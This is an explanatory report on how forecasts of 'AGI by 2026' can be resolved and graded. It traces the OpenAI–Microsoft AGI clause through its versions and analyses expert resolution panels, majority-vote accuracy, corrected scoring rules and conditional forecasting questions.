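Microsoft agreed to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, worth billions of dollars, if OpenAI achieved AGI. For almost seven years, outsiders had to piece together the test for AGI from announcements and leaks, whereas anyone can read the rules of Kapor and Kurzweil's $20,000 bet. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording of each version of the clause.

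### The Charter and the first deal

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. No money depended on the definition, and the Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a system meets it. To apply it, someone would have to decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and then compare the system with people across a very wide range of work, including nursing and plumbing. Software without a body might therefore fail to meet the definition, however clever it was.

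When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licensing therefore covered only technology short of AGI, but the announcement included no test for whether a system was AGI.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from the licence, so it stood to gain from its own decision. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare an impressive model to be AGI too early. Even without declaring AGI, OpenAI could use the threat of doing so as a bargaining tool.

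### $100 billion in profits

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a much more concrete test, based on documents OpenAI had given investors. Under a 2023 agreement, as Willison recounts, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

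This is a strange way to define intelligence, but it made sense as a business term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and the threshold was the amount needed to pay them in full. Microsoft could therefore lose its licence only once OpenAI's technology was capable of earning Microsoft everything it was due. The two companies could accept this term even if they disagreed about what counts as machine intelligence.

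Profits that OpenAI has already earned are also easy to check. Auditors can inspect the books, and Howard's clairvoyant could give the total without asking what anyone meant. But the reported wording refers to an *ability* to generate profits, which could mean a projection, and the reports give no time limit. A business that makes $5 billion a year has the ability to make $100 billion over twenty years. If OpenAI judged its own systems' ability, Microsoft still had reason to worry about an early declaration.

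The threshold can produce both false positives and false negatives as a measure of AGI. Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit a year, mostly without AI, and OpenAI could conceivably reach the same total by showing advertisements to users of a chatbot that was no better than people at most work. But a system that could do every job might earn very little if competitors sold something similar for less, or if running it cost nearly as much as customers would pay. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when the threshold became public, but those losses were poor evidence of how close its models were to human ability. Forecasting AGI under this definition would have required studying chip prices and competition at least as closely as AI research.

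### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, as part of a corporate restructuring, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Fortune called this a win for Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone. A confirmed declaration would have had these effects:

- OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft would end.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers.
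- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 whether or not AGI was found to have been reached, and they now included models built after AGI. Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from such a finding than under the original agreement. It also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, so for every $1 billion in shared revenue that it lost, its stake would entitle it to about $270 million of what OpenAI saved, ignoring taxes. Microsoft would still have preferred a finding that AGI had not been reached, because its stake would offset only part of the lost revenue.

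The panel could rule only on a declaration by OpenAI. If OpenAI made no declaration, or if Google built AGI first, the panel had nothing to verify. This limit suited a contract in which OpenAI was the party tempted to declare AGI too soon, but it would have made the panel a poor source for resolving a general forecast about AGI.

The agreement also included "compute thresholds" that would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds, saying only that they were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Engineers can measure computing power without agreeing on what AGI is, but a compute threshold regulates a model's size rather than its abilities.

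The public never learned how the panel would have decided. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, published a week after the announcement, points out that the companies had not defined AGI, given any criteria or named the panel's members. The announcement also left out how they would choose the members, what evidence OpenAI would have to provide, how many votes it would take to confirm AGI and whether the panel would publish its reasons. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. This confirmed that the contract had a definition, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether it was the Charter's definition, the $100 billion one or something else.

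Both companies' chief executives seemed skeptical of the concept. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. In March 2025 OpenAI had written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The contract still required a date for AGI, although any date is partly a matter of choice if progress is that gradual.

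Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This approach replaces one vague term with another and lets the forecasters write the criteria after seeing the result.

### The end of the clause

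On 27 April 2026, almost six months after announcing the panel, OpenAI published new terms. It would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total would be capped. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, though it would no longer be exclusive, and would stop paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

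| Version | What someone would have to observe | Who decides | Who gains from a yes | Who gains from a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter, 2018 | Systems outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Nobody named | Nobody, in money | Nobody, in money |
| Partnership, 2019 | "AGI", with no test in the announcement | OpenAI | OpenAI, which is free of the licence | Microsoft, which keeps it |
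| Agreement of 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | A declaration by OpenAI and the panel's confirmation | OpenAI, then the panel | OpenAI, which stops sharing revenue | Microsoft, which keeps its share and exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | Dates, revenue and a payment cap | Ordinary accounting | Nobody, under the published terms | Nobody, under the published terms |

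The April terms are far easier to enforce, but they no longer keep AGI itself outside the licence, as the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" seemed to in 2019. The companies had already given up most of that exclusion in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after the clause ended. Brockman told reporters "I think it might be about this model" at the press briefing where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constantin quotes him as leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then adding "I think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

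A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to the account quoted by Siegler, Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have had good reason to ask whether his remark "I think we're there" was a declaration, and he would probably have chosen his words more carefully. By September, the remark did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

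He was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with a test that people could run, but didn't propose such a test for AGI.

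Huang followed on 6 September, announcing that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to TechSpot, he had said the same in March, when he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called AGI a senseless milestone and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks. If he was right in March, Astra cannot have brought about AGI.

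Critics questioned both men's motives. TechSpot noted that Huang, while praising Astra, also pointed out that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming online. Siegler thought that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, which OpenAI had helped to overload, partly through its deal with Microsoft. These are good reasons not to let either man grade the forecast, but they don't show that the claim is false.

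Bauschard (2026) raises an objection more useful to a grader in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* Bauschard argues that Brockman was making a historical claim, that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of an era, and not reporting that Astra had passed an OpenAI measurement of AGI. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without all the features of later phones. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not show that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

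### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that this had been true long before current models.

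The proposed tests measure very different things. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra is software, so it can't attempt this test without a robot. In the robot student test, a machine has to earn a university degree by taking the same classes as people. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It is similar to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, but it gives a percentage instead of a yes or no.

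A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't account for through its design. The comparison lists evidence from earlier GPT models for this test, as it does for the Turing test. But the designers of a large neural network can't trace how it produces most of its output, so graders would first have to decide what "account for" means. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. A forecast that used this framework would have to name a level.

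The results on practical work bear most directly on the Charter's definition. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer tasks), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results can't show whether Astra outperforms people, but they do suggest that it often failed at work its developers wanted it to do.

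Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games is the most impressive result, but it depended heavily on the software around the model. Franzen (2026) notes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Nvidia had reported 100% on the public games in August using a special agent architecture. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that a top score is not proof of AGI.

The comparison has no pass mark, and choosing one would be hard. If a system had to pass every test, it would need to make coffee to count as AGI, and each newly proposed test would make the standard harder to meet. If passing any one test were enough, a game-playing system could qualify as AGI.

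### Grading "AGI by 2026"

Suppose someone predicted "AGI by 2026", meaning by the end of that year, and a grader has only the evidence from September. The grade depends on the definition:

| Definition of AGI | Relevant evidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Mixed results on computer tasks, nothing on physical work | No |
| Matches people at most economically valuable *cognitive* work | No comparison across occupations | Not shown |
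| Able to generate $100 billion in profits | OpenAI has not earned that much | No, unless projections count |
| Declared by OpenAI and confirmed by the panel | The clause ended in April | No, and it can no longer happen |
| Announced by OpenAI | Brockman's remarks at the briefing | Disputed |
| Recognised by OpenAI's president | "I think we're there" | Yes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Nobody has run the months-long search for failures | Not shown |

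Even "OpenAI's definition" doesn't identify a single row. The first row is the Charter's wording. Fortune paraphrases it as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as or better than a human, which leaves out physical work and accepts a tie. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, without mentioning work at all. (The Marcus–Brundage list would give a no, since AI was well short of eight tasks.)

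Some prediction markets avoid defining AGI by resolving only on what OpenAI announces. Struct reproduces the rules of a Polymarket question that resolves yes if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. Brockman, as president, is surely an official representative. Traders who bet on yes could cite his words "I think we're there" and the headlines saying that he had declared AGI, while those who bet on no could answer that he gave a personal opinion, left the decision to readers and didn't say yes when a reporter asked about a formal declaration. The argument for no is stronger on the main criterion, because an announcement that a company has created something normally involves the company saying so. But the rules also allow for "a consensus of credible reporting", and the reporters disagreed about what he had announced.

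Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists similar markets that rely on verification from OpenAI, with a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027. Someone who forecast 15% would get a Brier score of 0.02 if graders decided Brockman's words were not an announcement and 0.72 if they decided they were. Because an announcement no longer affects what OpenAI owes Microsoft, how these markets resolve depends partly on how useful the company thinks the word "AGI" is for publicity.

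If the forecaster gave a definition, the grader should use it, and a forecast that cited OpenAI's Charter should count as wrong on this evidence. A forecast of "AGI by 2026" with no definition is best graded as ambiguous, with its grades under the main definitions published alongside. Marking it wrong by default would be simpler, but it would count AI as having failed tests that nobody has run.

If, as Brockman suggests, people recognise the arrival of AGI only in hindsight, a grader could mark "AGI by 2026" wrong in January 2027, and historians could agree ten years later that AGI arrived with Astra. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI allows such late rulings, but a grader who allowed them here would have to leave the forecast open well past its deadline.

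## Expert panels that decide how a question resolves

OpenAI and Microsoft never told the public who would sit on their AGI panel or how it would reach a verdict. A 2019 plan for a panel that any forecasting project could use was much more open about both. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a small forecasting company called Parallel, proposed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, in which researchers with technical knowledge of AI would rule on questions that ordinary resolution criteria handle badly. Lagerros and Goldhaber also published a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions about AI progress. According to Parallel, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, paid for the dictionary and for running the council.

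### Four kinds of question

Counterfactual questions are about what people could do if they tried. In Lagerros and Goldhaber's example, someone in 2000 predicts that by 2020 a program will be able to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only by playing against itself. By 2020 this was very probably possible, because DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go that way. But according to Lagerros and Goldhaber, nobody had bothered to build such a program for Othello, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong. To do well under strict grading, a forecaster in 2000 would have had to think more about whether anyone would still care about Othello than about AI.

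They suggested asking the experts to imagine that someone ran the experiment with 2020 technology and limited resources, and to judge whether it would seem "with >95% confidence" that that person could create the program. A question worded like this could resolve without anyone running the test, which is what the Metaculus question on weakly general AI needs for Montezuma's Revenge.

The 95% threshold changes the forecast, though. Suppose a forecaster trusts the experts and sees a 50% chance that they end up 97% sure, a 30% chance that they end up 80% sure, and a 20% chance that they end up 10% sure. The forecaster then thinks the Othello program is about 75% likely to be possible (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.745). But the question resolves yes only in the first case, so the best forecast is 50%. A reader who missed the threshold would think the forecaster was much less optimistic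 about the technology than they are.

The council would also have handled three other kinds of question:

- Similarity questions come up when researchers drop one benchmark for another. OpenAI Five, for example, was a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. If later programs play a new version of the game, someone has to judge whether they are better than OpenAI Five.
- Definition-of-terms questions ask where a boundary lies, such as what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge". Programmers often reward a learning program for intermediate steps, and at some point it no longer learns from "first principles".
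- Valuation questions ask for an opinion. Instead of predicting the results of many experiments on a research agenda, forecasters predict how plausible the agenda will seem to a particular evaluator in three years. Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted evaluators whose opinions would be harder to predict than the research itself, so that forecasters would do best by studying the research.

One of the 76 questions combined a test with the council's judgement. It asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve yes if there was a credible report of that score on a set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper. It would also resolve yes if the council ruled that a competent lab was 95% likely to succeed if it tried, or ruled with 95% confidence that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive.

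If nobody runs the test, these extra routes protect a forecaster who is right about the technology. But they can only turn a no into a yes, so if developers had tuned a model to that one set of problems and it had scored 70%, the council could not have overruled the result. Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledged that they had no good way to handle such cases.

### Requests and verdicts

A project that wanted a ruling from the AI Forecasting Resolution Council had to submit the exact question and the date by which it needed an answer. According to the request form, forecasters should see the same wording. Parallel would reply within a week on whether the council could take the request, and might prepare a briefing for the members. Public requests would go into an open database, but organisations could also make private ones.

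The council would start with at least five members and might grow to 20 or more. Members had to be PhD students or more senior, and to understand that the letter of a question can differ from its intent. Parallel wanted them to come from a range of organisations and branches of AI. They would meet about once a quarter and settle a batch of questions by majority vote. In return for a symbolic fee, each member would publicly pledge to answer as well as they could, but they would not have to justify their votes.

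Parallel planned to add the council's verdicts to its dictionary to guide later cases. Votes without stated reasons are poorly suited to this. If the council rules that a program contains too much hard-coded knowledge and doesn't explain why, the next question writer knows the ruling on that program but not how much hard-coded knowledge is allowed.

### The dictionary, and what became of the council

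Lagerros and Goldhaber's *Dictionary* (2019) offered standard definitions so that authors wouldn't have to work out every term again. One of the 24 entries in Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median employee, with up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. This removes the ambiguity about cost, but the limit is so generous that a job could count as automatable decades before any firm wanted the machine. A "job" is an occupation on a list kept by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2019 the list had no entry for data scientists, so automating their work would not have counted. The bureau has since added them, so forecasters need to know which year's list applies.

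The dictionary has no entry for AGI, although another entry mentions artificial general intelligence "as defined above". Parallel's *Open Problems* lists the term as unresolved and gives four options: using numbered versions of AGI, choosing one definition, making a family tree of related definitions, or replacing the term with narrower ones.

The council doesn't seem to have got beyond an early trial. A copy of the dictionary from January 2026 was still version 0.3.0, the same as in 2019, and contained no verdicts. Parallel's *Guidelines* describes that version as "not yet stable". *Long list of AI questions*, from around 2023, words many of its questions for a "resolution council", but treats the council as something that still had to be set up.

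Two questions on their list show what such a council could and couldn't do. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The compilers expected that China would not publish the figure and that state and private spending would be hard to separate, so they left it to the council's best estimate. Another is how much risk of human extinction comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. The compilers doubted that a council should answer it, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A council in 2040 could study 16 years of Chinese spending, but if the training run caused no catastrophe, nobody would learn whether the risk had been 0.1% or 10%, and the council could only add its own guess.

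### Panels that people have used

Metaculus also uses the name "Resolution Council" for the person or group it can appoint to resolve a question. It reserves these councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the platform. Metaculus instructs its councils to choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and it can replace a member who is unavailable. These councils interpret the question's text, whereas the 2019 council would also have estimated the results of experiments that nobody had run.

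In the contest that included the Senate question, the outsiders consulted on disputed cases had to be "blind to our hypotheses and to the identity of participants". Judges who don't know who made a forecast can't favour a friend. But blinding doesn't help when a question is misleadingly worded, and judges would have read the requirement of 51 seats the same way whether or not they were blinded.

Kleros, an online arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its cryptocurrency token, and larger deposits increase the chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, while those who vote against it can lose part of their deposit. Anyone unhappy with the verdict can pay for an appeal to a larger jury. A question writer could send every question to Kleros or only the unclear ones. Random selection makes it harder to bribe jurors in advance. But like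 UMA's voters, jurors have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, and they may know little about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried using both a single judge and a crowd to resolve questions. One question in its 2022 tournament on existential risk was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for a book on superintelligent AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts gave this a 9% chance, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave it 1%. Forecasters had to consider how strict Bostrom would be and whether he would comment at all, so the gap could reflect a disagreement about AI or about Bostrom.

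The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, has more than 330 experts. It also has 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Three of the 18 questions in the panel's first report were about its own later judgments. For one, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for actual progress. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress.

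The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected. The chance of rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel expected to choose that description. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that description if progress really is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. Their answer to the institute's question should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. Someone with the same expectations about the panel who answers 23% would be giving rapid progress only a 4% chance. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% average is hard to interpret.

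### What a majority can fix

A panel usually has several members because a majority can be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time, meaning that they give the answer the question's author would give with all the facts. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942.

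So the majority is right about 94% of the time, and nine such judges would reach 98%.

Experts who read the same papers and know each other are unlikely to judge independently. The same impressive demonstration might mislead all of them, or they might share a reading of "human-level" that is common among AI researchers but differs from what the author meant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something misleads all five judges at once. For each judge to be right 80% of the time overall, they must be right 8/9 of the time in the remaining cases. A majority of five is then right in 98.8% of those cases, but only 0.9 × 98.8% ≈ 89% of the time overall.

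| Chance that all the judges make the same mistake | One judge is right | A majority of five is right | Limit with ever more judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the judges share all their mistakes, so five are no more accurate than one. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single judge. If most experts misread a question, so that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five independent judges is right 32% of the time.

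Parallel's rule that members come from different organisations and fields would have reduced shared mistakes somewhat, but all the members would still have been AI researchers. For a question about whether machines can do an accountant's job, replacing two of them with accountants might help more than adding ten researchers.

### Correcting for known errors

An organiser who knows how often a panel errs can correct the scores. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) adapts a technique that machine-learning researchers use when some training labels are wrong.

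Let *m* be the miss rate, the chance that the panel says "false" when the event happened, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that it says "true" when the event didn't happen. For a forecast of *p*, write *H* for the ordinary Brier score if the event happened, (1 − *p*)², and *N* for the score if it did not, *p*². The corrected score is

((1 − *f*)*H* − *mN*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) if the panel says "true", and

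((1 − *m*)*N* − *fH*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) if the panel says "false".

For a 70% forecast, *H* is 0.09 and *N* is 0.49. With a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the corrected scores are

(0.9 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.7 = −0.024 for "true", and

(0.8 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.547 for "false".

If the event happened, the panel says "true" 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09. If it didn't happen, the panel says "true" 10% of the time, so the average score is 0.1 × (−0.024) + 0.9 × 0.547 = 0.49. A panel that never erred would have given the forecaster these same scores.

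The error rates are the same as in this report's first example of predicting the graders, where a forecaster who believed 70% did best by reporting 59%. Under the corrected score, that forecaster does best by reporting 70%, because the expected score is the same as if the truth were known.

The correction makes individual scores harder to interpret. This forecaster would get a negative Brier score, which is better than perfect, for a forecast of only 70%. The scores also vary more from question to question. For someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, an organiser would need more than twice as many questions to measure the average score as precisely as with a perfect panel. The noise grows as *m* + *f* approaches 1. At exactly 1, the verdicts are uninformative and the formula doesn't work.

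An organiser also has to find out the error rates. Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from how often judges agree, without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose 60% of the events in a large set happened, and the judges err independently at the rates above. A given judge will say "true" in 52% of cases, two judges will both say it in 38.8%, and three will all say it in 30.8%. Only one pair of error rates fits these figures if the organiser knows that more than half of the events happened, and the organiser doesn't need to know the exact share.

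But the method fails if the judges make the same mistakes. If they all erred on the same cases, any one, two or three of them would say "true" in the same 52% of cases. The organiser would conclude that 52% of the events happened and that the judges never err.

In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe a large practical use of the correction. A US defence research agency wanted to know how far to trust the claims in about 3,000 social-science publications. Other researchers would repeat only about 100 of the studies with new data and check about 150 more against existing data. The team therefore used the participants' forecasts to estimate which claims were true and how reliable that estimate was. This let the team score forecasters and award prizes every month, long before any replication results arrived. The team acknowledged that it couldn't be sure the winners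 were the best forecasters.

That project had hundreds of similar claims to learn from, but a panel judging the arrival of AGI would not have them. An organiser could first test the panellists on easier questions, but would have to assume that they are equally reliable on the AGI question.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about expert resolution is that people end up forecasting what the experts will decide instead of what will happen. How much this matters depends on how accurate the panel is. If a single judge errs 20% of the time in either direction, someone who believes 70% should report 62%. With five independent, equally accurate judges deciding by majority vote, they should report 68%, which is close enough to 70% that most readers wouldn't be misled.

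A question writer can also ask separately about the event and the panel's verdict. A critic of the Forecasting Research Institute's question suggested asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress and then for the panel's likely verdict. Nobody can score the first answer objectively, but it shows what the expert thinks about AI. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, defended asking about the panel, arguing that even an expert who would call progress rapid whatever happens can say something useful about how colleagues will vote. That is a good reason to ask about the verdict, but unless experts also give their own probability, readers can't tell whether they doubt the technology or the panel.

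Experts also cost money. Parallel's estimates imply that each member of the 2019 council would have spent five to nine hours on a batch of questions, including overhead. For five members that is 25 to 45 hours, or $5,000 to $9,000 at $200 an hour. This seems cheap for ten questions that might influence government policy, but far too expensive for a question that 20 people answer for fun. A panel of hundreds costs much more. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, though that panel mainly makes forecasts.

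The simplest way to save money is to call in experts only when people disagree about a resolution, as the contest did. Liu and colleagues describe another method, which they call a decision market. Suppose the panel rules on a random 5% of the questions, and the organiser multiplies the payoffs on those questions by 20. Forecasters can then expect the same reward as if the panel ruled on every question, so they have a reason to work on all of them. But their actual rewards will depend much more on luck, and the method is no use to someone who cares about one particular question.

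A panel formed in 2019 may not last long enough to resolve a question about 2045. If each member had a 5% chance of leaving every year, about a quarter would remain by then, or one or two members out of five. Their replacements might have different standards, and the standards of those who stayed might change. A researcher who found a result "equally impressive" in 2019 could find it trivial after two decades of progress.

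Written precedents and fixed definitions limit this drift. Under Parallel's rules, a forecast can name the dictionary version it relies on, so later changes to the definitions don't affect it. If the author cites the dictionary without a version number, the latest stable release applies, and the forecaster takes the risk that the meaning has changed. An author who wants a term to differ from its dictionary meaning marks it with ^. This system is sensible for terms that have been defined, but AGI was not one of them. It also needs an organisation to maintain the definitions and appoint new judges. Kapor and Kurzweil gave the Long Now Foundation the power to fill a vacant seat, which is probably safer than relying on a small company with a grant.

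Finally, people who know enough to judge advanced AI often work for the companies that build it, own shares in them or have publicly predicted the outcome. A single biased judge can make a wrong verdict much more likely. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority vote. Four members are independent and right 80% of the time, while the fifth always votes that AGI has arrived. If it has not, the panel will wrongly announce its arrival 18% of the time, compared with 6% if the fifth member were as independent and accurate as the others.

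Parallel planned to publish the council's membership, which would have let outsiders spot conflicts of interest. But it considered keeping confidential who said what, which would have stopped anyone from checking whether a company's employee had voted in the company's favour. Hiding the forecasters' names from the judges works well for a contest but does little for a question about AGI, because the judges will know which company built the system. An organiser could exclude anyone with a financial interest, though this might rule out many of the people who understand the system best.

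The panel could also require four yes votes out of five instead of a simple majority. If one member always votes yes, this reduces the chance of a false announcement from 18% to 3%. But if AGI has arrived, the panel's chance of failing to recognise it rises from 3% to 18%.

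## Conditional questions

A conditional question is scored only if a stated condition comes true, and is void otherwise. A panel can rule on whether human-level AI arrived by 2045, but forecasters may have to wait until then for a score. Conditional questions can bring part of the scoring forward. They also let people forecast the effects of AGI without first agreeing on what the term means.

### How a conditional pair works

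Metaculus builds its conditional pairs from two existing questions, a "parent" that supplies the condition and a "child" that people forecast. In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent is whether Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would have more than 5% of the search market in March 2024. The child is whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion in market value by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing passed 5% and at 44% if it didn't.

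Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other. If Bing fell short and Alphabet declined anyway, the 44% forecast would get a Brier score of (1 − 0.44)² = 0.31, and the 56% forecast would get none. The parent must be a yes-or-no question, but the child's answer can also be a date or a number, as *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* explains.

A forecaster's best report for each branch of a conditional pair is the probability that the child question resolves yes, given that the branch isn't annulled. The same is true of any question that might be annulled, but in a conditional pair readers can see the condition.

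### From interviews to indicators

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used conditional forecasts to look for possible events in the coming decades that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and had to raise the probability of extinction a lot. The interviewee picked the best event and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that event happened. The interviewee then repeated these steps for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result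 was a conditional tree, a series of events that each change the probability of the final outcome. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top question.

The institute's staff lost some of the original meaning when they turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One expert imagined AI depriving many people of control over their own lives in some administrative domain, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question lists five ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, but leaves out the inadequate response. Another expert worried that small groups would be able to create an extinction-level virus. The finished question is instead whether enough members of an expert panel think this will be possible and cheap within 70 years.

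A third idea was that someone would build an advanced AI able to plan and to understand its strategic position. This became the question of whether Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whose definition the expert had used, would say he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. The short-range indicators made from a broad question can still depend on vague terms or human judges.

### What an indicator is worth

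Suppose an indicator due in 2030 has a 40% chance of happening. A forecaster puts the chance of human-level AI by 2045 at 80% if it happens and 35% if it doesn't. The overall forecast is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.53.

Someone who believes 53% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.249. After learning how the indicator came out, the same person will report either 80% or 35%, and the expected score is

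0.4 × (0.8 × 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.35 × 0.65) = 0.064 + 0.1365 = 0.200.

The indicator therefore removes about a fifth of the expected penalty. It would remove none if the two conditional forecasts were equal, and very little if the indicator were almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

McCaslin and colleagues used the logarithmic score instead. Their "value of information" is how much the answer to a question would improve the expected logarithmic score on extinction. They divide it by the improvement from learning the final outcome, which makes people who start at 0.1% comparable with people who start at 20%. In the example, the expected penalty falls from 0.691 to 0.589, so the indicator is worth about 15% of the maximum.

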